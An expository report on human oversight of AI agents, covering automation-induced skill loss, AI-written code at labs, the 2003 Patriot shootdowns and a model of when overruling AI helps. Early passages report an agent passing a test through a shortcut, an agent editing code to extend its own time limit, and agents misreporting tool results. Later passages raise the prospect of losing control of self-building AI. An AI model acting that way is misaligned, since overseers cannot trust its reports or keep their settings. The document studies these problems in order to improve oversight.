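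In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) write that agents also decide how to do a task. A user supplies a goal, the language model turns it into a plan, and the agent carries out the plan with its tools. Passi and Singh call the space between the user's request and the agent's actions the "goal-plan-execution gap". Things can go wrong both in making the plan and in carrying it out.

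Their best example comes from a computational biology lab where researchers were testing agents on routine analyses. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

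A researcher at the lab also described an error that can occur when an agent passes data between two programming languages, even though both are working correctly. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, and MATLAB numbers it 1. If the agent ignores this, every label in a video analysis shifts by one frame and describes the wrong moment. The code still runs without reporting an error, and the graph looks plausible.

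An agent can change a setting its user chose. When the company Sakana AI tested an agent that automates research, some experiments ran past their time limit, and the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A user who knew only the original setting would have been wrong about how the system was working.

Reading an agent's records to find out what it did can take a long time. Passi and Singh describe a case in which researchers asked a system of five agents which two US presidents' birth cities are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. A caseworker checking forty such logs would need about 20 hours, and she might still not learn why the agents had chosen a particular tool or dropped a constraint.

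Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe further ways for information to get lost. Many agents divide their work among a planner, an executor and an evaluator, and the exchanges between these parts can obscure important facts before a person sees any output. Agents may invent tools that don't exist, call real ones with the wrong parameters or misreport the results. In a group of agents, one may fail to pass on information that another needs, or fail to ask for it, as human developers and integrators also do. Mitchell and colleagues also report that experienced programmers assume an agent will follow its plan, and so overlook anything that goes wrong between plan and execution.

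Both works argue that the burden of catching these failures falls mostly on users, who lack the means to do so. Passi and Singh observe that builders can more easily add a confirmation prompt than give a usable account of what the agent has done. The argument that users bear most of the burden is plausible, but the two works don't support it independently, because Samir Passi is an author of both. One is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, and the other relies heavily on a single laboratory. Neither measures how often divided knowledge causes an agent to fail in ordinary work, and Passi and Singh accept that better agents will fail less often.

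### Why division of knowledge usually works in engineering

Complex products don't depend on one person understanding all of them. Flying is very safe, even though airline pilots and turbine designers can't do each other's jobs. But specialists can rely on each other's work only under certain conditions, several of which did not hold at Boeing and Knight.

One condition is that other people can rely on how each part behaves without knowing what is inside it. Boeing had fitted an earlier version of MCAS to a military tanker. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the tanker's version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and had limited power to push the nose down. Pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the stick, as they would naturally do if the nose dropped. Tanker pilots could therefore manage with much less knowledge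 of MCAS than 737 MAX pilots needed.

People also need to hear when something they rely on changes. The FAA official who agreed to shorten the pilots' manual was relying on an understanding of MCAS that had become outdated that morning. Boeing also did not update the certification plans to describe the expanded function.

Someone also has to test the assembled system, including what happens when a part fails. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* says Boeing did not test repeated false activations or the full 2.5 degrees of movement in a simulator. Knight never retested Power Peg after moving its counter.

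Finally, failures have to be visible so that people can trace them and correct the design. Müller and colleagues contrast AI advice on war with cryptography, where users know what they want and a failure becomes visible when the enemy acts on a message it should not have been able to read. With advice on war, nobody can check what would have happened if a country had not fought. The benefits office falls between these two cases. A wrongly refused claimant may appeal, but if she gives up, nobody learns about the missing lease.

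AI agents make all of these conditions harder to meet. A supplier can't fully specify how a language model will respond to an instruction, and may replace the model while the contractor's instructions stay the same. Testing is a bigger problem, because an agent chooses its steps afresh for each task, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list all possible sequences of actions in advance. The agent in effect does part of the integrator's job every time it runs, and may combine its tools in a way no person has reviewed.

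Users could reduce this freedom by spelling out the whole method in advance. The biologists discussed how much of the method to include in their prompts. Passi and Singh conclude that an agent given too little guidance has to guess, while providing too much takes so much effort that delegating is no longer worthwhile. The right amount presumably depends on the task. The office could write down the method for a routine benefits decision once and reuse it thousands of times, which is much less practical for new research.

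Some of these gaps are also easy to fix. If the search tool reported "20 of 26 files", the caseworker would have a good chance of noticing the problem with the lease. But someone has to know enough about both the tool and the claims to ask for that change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns this kind of responsibility to whoever operates the orchestration layer (the software that distributes work among agents), who should maintain coherent oversight across the whole chain. In the benefits office, the operator is the IT contractor, whose contract may have ended when the agent went live.

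## How handing work to AI wears down the understanding people had

Suppose the benefits office's caseworkers have assessed claims by hand for years, the contractor has explained the new agent to them, and they know which of its drafts to doubt. The agent then starts drafting every decision. Five years later, the same caseworkers may struggle to explain what is wrong with a bad draft, even if the system and the rules haven't changed, because understanding fades when people stop using it. Colleagues who joined after the agent was introduced may never have had that understanding.

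### Why supervision depends on practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants where a computer controlled the process. Designers automated what they could and left a human operator to check that the automation was working and to take over when it wasn't. Both jobs require knowledge that operators used to gain by running the plant themselves.

Bainbridge argued that this knowledge disappears because people can recall something quickly only if they use it often, and because they learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute, since people forget most of what they never apply. Operators also have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

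She reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. In the benefits office, the first people to oversee the agent remember how to assess a claim, but their successors have only read drafts. Oversight could work well for years and then get worse as the older staff retire, even if the software stays the same.

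Checking a computer's decisions is difficult even for an operator with the right knowledge. A plant uses a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and do so faster, so nobody can verify each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

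Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may need the most spending on training. Organisations are tempted to reduce training instead, as the US Army did for Patriot missile crews. Her paper is a short argument based on earlier studies of operators. It makes a good case that unused knowledge fades, but doesn't estimate how fast this happens or how much practice would prevent it.

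### From writing decisions to approving them

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, extend the argument to AI that delivers finished work. In the benefits office, the process they describe would go like this:

1. **People stop constructing solutions.** A caseworker who writes a decision herself has to choose which documents matter and notice what is missing. With a finished draft in front of her, she only has to judge whether it is plausible.
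2. **Intermediate checks vanish.** She used to work out the claimant's income, then the size of the household, then the dates, and could catch an error at each stage. The agent goes straight from the files to the draft.
3. **Fluent output ends the search for errors.** She stops checking when the draft sounds right, instead of when she has tested it against the documents and the rules.
4. **Unchecked assumptions pile up.** Lin and colleagues call this accumulation "cognitive debt". Nobody notices it while the cases are ordinary, because most of the drafts are correct.
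5. **Something unusual happens.** A change in the law makes hundreds of drafts wrong in the same way. She has to work out which assumption failed, and finds that she can't.

Even a conscientious caseworker can go through all five steps. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the way the work is organised, which no longer gives her a reason to think a claim through. They distinguish this loss from automation bias. A caseworker who questions every draft may still lose the ability to work out the right answer, while one who trusts the drafts may approve too much today but still know enough to recover when something goes wrong.

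Lin and colleagues support the individual steps with earlier research, but they did not follow a group of workers through the whole process. The order is plausible, though some steps might well happen in an office without the others. For instance, a caseworker who handles appeals still has to reconstruct decisions regularly, whatever the agent does for her colleagues.

### Whether understanding collapses at a threshold

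Lin and colleagues propose a minimum, the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It is the least understanding that a person in a particular role must retain, while working with AI, for her oversight to be meaningful. She needs three capacities:

- **Verification** is the ability to test an output beyond its surface plausibility, for example by finding a contradiction or an unsupported step.
- **Reconstruction** is the ability to rebuild the reasoning under time pressure, without relying on the AI's summary.
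- **Boundary awareness** is the ability to recognise when a task should stop, perhaps because evidence is missing, and to pass the case to someone else.

On this account, strength in one capacity can't make up for the loss of another. A caseworker who can spot a contradictory draft but can't redo the calculation knows that something is wrong but not what the claimant should receive. The standard doesn't require people to be able to do the whole job by hand. A doctor, for example, doesn't have to make every diagnosis without AI, but she should be able to list possible diagnoses and notice when the evidence contradicts one.

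An organisation can use the three capacities to decide what to test, but not how well a person has to do. Lin and colleagues also make the stronger claim that oversight often collapses at a threshold instead of declining steadily, but they haven't shown this. Their curve is an illustration without data, and they leave it to future studies to find out which capacities decline under which kinds of automation. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) presents a formal model in which people accumulate AI-assisted work that they could not reproduce, verify or correct alone, but such a model can only show what follows from its assumptions. To show a real threshold, researchers would have to test people with many levels of understanding and find a sudden drop in how often they handle failures.

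A steady decline can also look like a collapse. If a serious fault occurs once every two years, a caseworker may deal with one and fail at the next, although her knowledge has faded a little every month in between. Small losses also multiply. Suppose that diagnosing a fault takes five steps, and that she must get all of them right:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all five right |
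|---|---|
| 95% | 77% |
| 85% | 44% |
| 75% | 24% |
| 65% | 12% |

Her overall success falls much faster than her skill at each step, but it doesn't suddenly collapse unless there is a deadline. If she needs three hours to trace a fault and the payments stop in two, she fails completely, whereas a slightly quicker colleague might succeed. But the level of skill needed to meet the deadline differs for every fault, so it doesn't give the office one level of understanding to aim for. The threshold makes more sense as a pass mark, like the one in a driving test. It can help the office decide who may approve decisions, even if nobody suddenly becomes reliable at that score.

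### Programmers learning with and without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people still learn a task when AI helps them do it. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. More than half had at least seven years' experience. The researchers randomly assigned 26 to work with an AI assistant and 26 to work without one.

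The researchers gave all participants written instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, and asked them to work as fast as possible. The AI assistant ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that could write complete, correct solutions to both tasks. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI. The quiz tested whether they could find errors, read code and understand the ideas behind Trio.

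The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap is about three quarters of a standard deviation, and one this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if AI had no effect. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, which anyone supervising AI-written code needs to do. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance. However, all 26 people with AI finished the second task, while four of those without it ran out of time.

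Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it ran into more errors. The typical participant in that group encountered three, compared with one in the AI group, and more of that group's errors involved Trio's own concepts. This fits Bainbridge's view that people learn a process by acting on it and seeing what happens.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they used the assistant:

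| Use of AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
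| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The people in the first and last rows worked in nearly the same way, but those in the last row also asked follow-up questions. Copying the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the scores, much as keeping a log didn't make Bainbridge's operators notice the numbers. But these groups are tiny, and participants chose how they used the AI. Curious programmers may both ask more questions and learn more, so the table can't show that a careless user would score 86% if told to ask follow-up questions.

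Random assignment makes the overall result better evidence, but the size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier pilot with 20 people found an effect more than twice as large and a significant time saving. The main experiment covered one library and about an hour's work, and the participants had no professional reason to remember it. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to leave people with even less knowledge than a chat assistant does, because agents need less human participation. That seems likely, but this experiment didn't test it.

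The study also measured a failure to gain understanding, and couldn't show whether experts lose the understanding they already have. In the benefits office, its findings apply more to the new recruit who starts out using the agent than to the caseworker with twenty years' experience.

In a better-known experiment with similar limits, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), participants who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain networks, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some effects persisted when they later wrote without help.

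*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) points out that only 18 people took part in the last session, and Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue in a commentary that the findings could be interpreted more conservatively. Brain connectivity also doesn't measure understanding. The recall result matters more for oversight, because a caseworker who can't remember what is in a decision she signed will struggle to defend it.

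### When AI helps people learn

Other experiments have found that AI can increase understanding. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 210 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, some with access to ordinary AI tools and some without. All then took tests without AI. Access to AI raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile, and the gain was still there a week later. It had little effect on the quality of the essays.

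This result seems to contradict Shen and Tamkin's, but differences between the experiments may explain why. The students were assigned to learn about a topic, whereas the programmers were trying to finish a task quickly. The tests also measured different things, and although a clear explanation can teach someone facts and concepts, finding errors probably takes more practice. Neither experiment tested whether these differences account for the results.

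*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site that doesn't enforce any restriction on AI, from 2018 to 2025. It linked them to the entry lists of two major contests that ban AI and supervise participants in person. The patterns are consistent with the contests admitting people who use AI alongside practice and excluding those who use it instead of practice. Two programmers could therefore submit equally good work on the site and have very different skills. Yao didn't assign people to different ways of using AI, so the study can't prove that how they used it caused the difference. But it suggests that a manager who sees only AI-assisted work can't tell which of her staff still understand it.

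*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments have repeatedly found that people perform better while using AI, but that their ability afterwards is unchanged or lower. The results depend heavily on how people interact with the AI. These experiments are too small to show what is happening across whole professions. A larger analysis, also summarised in *PAUSE*, covered 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem AI could solve for them and did worse on later supervised tests of what they remembered.

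*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) found that neither senior students nor those with more AI experience automatically used AI responsibly. It raises the possibility of a cycle in which students delegate work, become less able to do it and then delegate more. There is less evidence about workplaces. According to *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom.

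### AI laboratories

AI companies have handed an unusually large share of their own work to AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The share of Anthropic's merged code written by its model Claude rose from low single digits in February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

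Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If an engineer used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code, reading eight times as much with the same care would take her whole working day. Some of the extra code may be routine or easy to skim, so reviewers' workload may have grown less than eightfold.

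Anthropic also measures how much of its research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. In August 2026 the share was 26%. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of this without understanding the work. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on productivity and on how often people intervene, but none on what their staff understand.

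Bodkin and colleagues collected statements from employees who describe losing this understanding themselves. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. Three people can't represent thousands of staff, and those who feel fully in control have less reason to post about it. But the statements show that skilled developers can lose track of their own projects.

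The laboratories' code reviews are private, so Bodkin and colleagues studied public reviews in 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that do AI work. In these projects, a programmer proposes a change, and other people can review it and comment on particular lines. The researchers compared early 2024, before coding agents were in use, with October 2025 to June 2026. They separately analysed accounts that had merged at least 300 changes in any quarter, since their owners use automation tools to submit changes in bulk.

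| Accepted changes | Share reviewed by another person | Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77% in early 2024, 79% in June 2026 | 4.0 in early 2024, 1.8 in June 2026 |
| Detected AI use | None in early 2024, 71% in June 2026 | None in early 2024, 1.4 in June 2026 |
| Bulk accounts | 49% in early 2024, 20% in June 2026 | 1.8 in early 2024, 0.8 in June 2026 |

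Outside the bulk accounts, people still review most changes, but they comment much less on each line. Judging from the monthly data, they wrote about twice as many comments in June 2026 as in January 2024, but on about five times as many lines, so the lower rate doesn't mean that they have become lazy. The projects in the data changed over time, but the comment rate fell by a similar amount in the 332 repositories active throughout.

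The figures are weaker evidence about understanding. Reviewers may write fewer comments because the code is cleaner, or because automated reviewers catch the simple mistakes first. The line counts include software-generated files, which nobody would normally read closely. The researchers could detect AI only when it left traces, so some of the changes in the first row probably contain AI-written code. The gap in review rates between the first two rows disappears when the researchers weight projects by number of contributors. Bodkin and colleagues use the data to argue for audits of what researchers understand, but they acknowledge that a fall in comments doesn't prove poor comprehension, nor would steady figures prove it was good.

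### Understanding the task, the output and the AI

Delegating work to AI has different effects on people's understanding of the task, of the AI's output, and of the AI itself. A researcher who no longer reads the code an AI writes for her may still be an excellent programmer, but she doesn't understand that code. She may also know a good deal about the AI, such as which kinds of bugs it tends to introduce.

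Knowledge of the task fades slowly through lack of practice, or never develops in people who start out with AI. Bainbridge worried about losing this kind of knowledge, and Shen and Tamkin's quiz mostly measured it. Knowledge of the output can be missing from the first day. A programmer who writes 500 lines of code herself learns what they do along the way, but if an agent writes them overnight, she knows nothing about them until she reads them, however skilled she is. The open-source data are about knowledge of the output.

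Working with an AI every day can improve a person's knowledge of it, at least until a new version makes different mistakes. But daily use won't teach them how the AI's weights produce those mistakes, which its developers can only partly explain. Bodkin and colleagues allow for this limit. They think researchers should thoroughly understand the design and behaviour of the code they are responsible for, but shouldn't have to explain a model's internal workings any better than the rest of the field can.

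If researchers at an AI laboratory don't understand the code their AI writes, they may not understand the next model either, because some of that code trains and tests it. Suppose an agent writes a program to remove damaged text from the training data, and the program also removes most of the Welsh text. If nobody reads the program, the researchers may find months later that the new model is poor at Welsh and not know why. Bodkin and colleagues warn that such flaws can be hard to detect, and expensive to fix because the laboratory has to retrain the model. Anthropic has described a more extreme possibility, in which AI systems build their successors with no human limit on the pace. Rare cases of misaligned behaviour could then compound and, in the company's words, quoted by The Decoder, keep "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

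The benefits office could create a milder version of this problem if it trains its next model on past decisions. Many of those decisions will be drafts that caseworkers approved because they sounded right. The new model will learn any errors in them as correct answers, and the same caseworkers who missed those errors will check its work.

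## What overseers can no longer do without system understanding

Oversight consists of several tasks, each of which requires particular knowledge of the system. Caseworkers who no longer understand the benefits system can still open the queue, read a draft and press a button, so their oversight may look unchanged from the outside.

| Act of oversight | What the overseer needs to know |
|---|---|
| Setting limits | The conditions under which the system tends to fail |
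| Spotting abnormal behaviour | What the system normally does with the inputs it is getting |
| Judging an output | Which outputs are likely to be wrong |
| Choosing an intervention | What each control does in the current mode |
| Learning from a failure | What caused it, and where else the same cause is at work |

An office that doesn't know where its agent fails will probably set limits on something easy to measure, such as the size of the payment. Suppose the agent drafts decisions on 1,000 claims, and 60 of those claims have more than 20 files. It gets half of those 60 wrong because its search tool returns only 20 files. If the office sends those 60 claims to a caseworker, she sees all 30 errors. If it sends her the 60 claims with the largest payments instead, she sees about two of the errors, assuming that claims with large payments don't tend to have more files.

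CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that military decision-support systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. It advises commanders to set when, where and in what context their staff may use such systems. Commanders can do this well only if they know what the training data covered.

To spot abnormal behaviour, an overseer needs an idea of what is normal. Sometimes a count is enough, as when a queue of flags grows from 40 to 240. But a harmful change can look exactly like a useful one. Richard and colleagues imagine a military agent that reorders priorities during an operation. It may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misinterpreted the commander's intent, and the commander can't tell which unless she knows the agent's assumptions.

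A caseworker who knows nothing about the agent can still check a draft by reworking the claim from the documents, but she rarely has time to do this for every draft. Suppose she gets forty drafts a day, two of them wrong, and can redo eight. If she picks the eight at random, she will find about two of the ten errors in a five-day week. If she knows that the agent makes its mistakes on claims with a recent change of address, and there are eight such drafts a day, she can find all ten.

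Interventions go wrong when a control does something other than what the overseer expects, as happened when Knight Capital's staff removed the new code. The benefits office might have a "Pause" button that stops the agent from drafting new decisions but lets approved suspensions go out at midnight. A caseworker who presses it to protect 200 tenants will wrongly believe that they are safe. Knowing the controls isn't always enough either. In studies of remote supervision that Richard and colleagues reviewed, the time available was one of the strongest predictors of how well people took over, and often mattered more than experience.

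After a failure, an overseer who can't trace the cause can correct only the individual case. The office pays the claimant whose lease went missing and tells everyone to be more careful, but the search tool still returns only 20 files. Richard and colleagues sensibly recommend recording when and why operators reject a recommendation, but an analyst can learn little from records that say only "looked wrong".

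### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

All five acts went wrong in some way when the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three people. Patriot's software classifies each object its radar tracks, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar), and displays the class as a symbol. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

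*Patriot Wars* (2017) is by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. He traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He explains that Patriot operates lower down, in more cluttered airspace, where software is much more likely to misidentify a track. The Army therefore initially told crews not to use automatic mode. It changed that guidance after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, apparently with great success. According to Bode and Watts, official figures showed Patriot destroying 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report put the overall rate below 9%.

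The Army came to trust automatic mode, and gave crews less training and experience. Hawley writes that training consisted largely of rote drills. He also complains that automatic mode had few "decision leverage points", meaning points where an operator could influence an engagement. Operators could bring in outside information about a track, halt the engagement before launch or abort the missile in flight, but each of these required them to doubt the software within a minute or less.

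Conditions in 2003 also differed greatly from those the Patriot system was designed for. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) puts the shootdown at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, though some later accounts give the 24th. It happened as follows:

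1. The Tornado began its descent. The Patriot software had very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, based on types from all over the world instead of the known threat from Iraq, and the Tornado's flight path met them.
2. The battery sent out a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, probably because of a power failure that its crew had no way of noticing. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted type of query, but nobody had loaded the codes.
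3. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and couldn't see the wider picture of air traffic.
4. The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died.

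According to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Paul Scharre's 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security, this battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person approved the shot. The British investigators thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, if the crew had waited.

The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, on 2 April:

1. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The batteries could stay in automatic mode, but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready.
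2. Radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (2024) explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could create such "ghost tracks".
3. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare for an engagement.
4. In automatic mode, a ready launcher fires at any active threat, so his order had the effect of an order to fire.
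5. The missile reached the area, found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18, killing the pilot. This last step is Hawley's explanation. CNAS calls it only a possibility.

Commanders had introduced the standby rule to get a second look before each shot. It gave people another chance to intervene, but whoever used it needed to know what "ready" meant in automatic mode.

The two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements. *Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, because it includes an American F-16 whose pilot fired on a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked on to him. Across 41,000 sorties, there was about one shootdown per 20,000. The 18% figure excludes the times crews correctly held their fire. There may have been many of these, since a reporter embedded with the batteries, quoted by Bode and Watts, said that operators saw false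 targets and wondered whether they were real.

Poor awareness and poor system understanding both contributed:

| Aircraft | Poor awareness | Poor system understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | The crew could not see the wider air traffic | Their training had not covered the software's tendency to mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles |
| F/A-18 | The director believed in a missile that did not exist, and may not have known which mode the batteries were in | He may not have remembered that a ready launcher would fire by itself |

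The training gap in the Tornado case was avoidable. According to a passage from Scharre quoted in *Machine Failing*, operational testing had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or added it to operator training. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that the identification equipment's poor performance, seen in many exercises, had never led to a robust fix.

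Better understanding might still not have saved either aircraft. Only one of the eight contributory factors in the British report concerns training and firing doctrine. *Machine Failing* mainly blames how the Army and its contractor, Raytheon, developed the software, with operators testing it only when it was too late to change the basic design. It argues that even experienced crews would have had too little time and information to overrule the system. If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had known about the fault, they could have waited a few seconds, but waiting might have killed them if the missile had been real. In the other shootdown, the tactical director might have given the same order even if he had known exactly what it would do, because he thought a ballistic missile was coming.

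Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, which goes further than these facts require. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, in a paper later published as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, so he is partly defending his own prediction. But the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and it recommended more operator involvement and control. Neither Hawley nor the Board wanted to abandon automation. Hawley and colleagues consider it unavoidable because missiles now approach too fast for people to manage without it.

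### When overruling an AI does more good than harm

More intervention isn't always better. Suppose an AI makes *N* two-way decisions, such as paying or refusing a claim, and gets a share *p* of them wrong. An overseer overturns a share *h* of the wrong decisions and a share *f* of the right ones. Overturning a wrong decision makes it right, and overturning a right one makes it wrong, so:

change in correct decisions = *N* × [*hp* − *f*(1 − *p*)]

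Review increases the number of correct decisions only if *hp* is greater than *f*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the AI is wrong, *h* is the probability that the overseer overturns a wrong decision, and *f* is the probability that she overturns a right one. Equivalently, *h*/*f* must be greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. When the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the overseer must be more than 19 times (0.95/0.05) as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. When the AI is wrong 1% of the time, she must be more than 99 times as likely.

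The table shows what happens with 1,000 decisions:

| Overseer | AI error rate | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overturns 70% of wrong and 1% of right decisions | 5% | 35 | 9.5 | +25.5 |
| Overturns 20% of all decisions at random | 5% | 10 | 190 | −180 |
| Overturns 70% of wrong and 1% of right decisions | 1% | 7 | 9.9 | −2.9 |

The overseer in the last row is as good as the one in the first, but she now does slight harm because the AI has improved. The random sceptic does far more harm. Simply telling caseworkers to be more suspicious could have a similar result, because suspicion raises *f* along with *h*. They need some way to tell wrong decisions from right ones, such as knowing where the system fails or having a document that the AI never saw.

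The model rests on several assumptions, and changing them can reverse the result:

- **Both kinds of error cost the same.** If each of the AI's errors does ten times as much harm as each error the overseer introduces, the required ratio at a 1% error rate falls from 99 to 9.9. For a Patriot crew, the costs of firing and not firing are both enormous, and nobody can compare them in a minute.
- **There are only two options.** If a claimant could be owed any of several amounts, an overseer may replace one wrong amount with another. If she finds the right one only half the time, the gain in the first row drops from 25.5 to 8.
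- **The overseer's accuracy stays the same when the AI improves.** It may well get worse, since people check less when errors are rare, and the errors that remain may be harder to spot.
- **Review is free and ends in a decision.** In practice it takes time. On the other hand, a caseworker who is unsure can ask for another document instead of overturning the draft.

The model also covers only one oversight task, judging outputs. An overseer with a net change of −2.9 might still be worth having if she is the one who notices that the search tool is dropping files.

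### How often people catch an AI's errors

Recent experiments suggest that people often miss an AI adviser's errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered questions either unaided or after seeing the AI's two most likely answers. Seeing these answers helped considerably when the AI's own answer was right. When it was wrong, people were correct 24.6% of the time, compared with 19.3% unaided, a difference small enough to be chance. The low unaided score shows that these questions were hard for people too, so blind trust in the AI can't fully explain why they missed its errors.

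Showing people an AI's reasons can make them less accurate when the AI is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of assistance on people labelling items. When the model was wrong, accuracy fell most among those who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgements together. Their odds of choosing the right label were about 54% lower than those of unaided raters. At those odds, someone who would be right half the time alone would be right only about 32% of the time with this assistance. Raters who saw only the model's overall judgement also did slightly worse than unaided raters, but that could have been chance.

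Doctors show a similar pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms. They believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column below combines the other two for suggestions that are wrong 30% of the time, as in those 40:

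| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | About 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | About 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | About 71% |

Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. By this rough calculation, only the very experienced radiologists did slightly better. The effect in a clinic could be quite different, because the suggestions were simulated and a 30% error rate is high. Still, even radiologists with years of practice missed more than half of the errors.

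*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice made diagnoses less accurate than those made without help. It also reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check, and that explanations don't consistently help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, physicians often kept the same answer or gave a worse one after seeing a biased response from a language model. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the study's estimates range from about a sixfold to more than a five-thousandfold increase in the odds.

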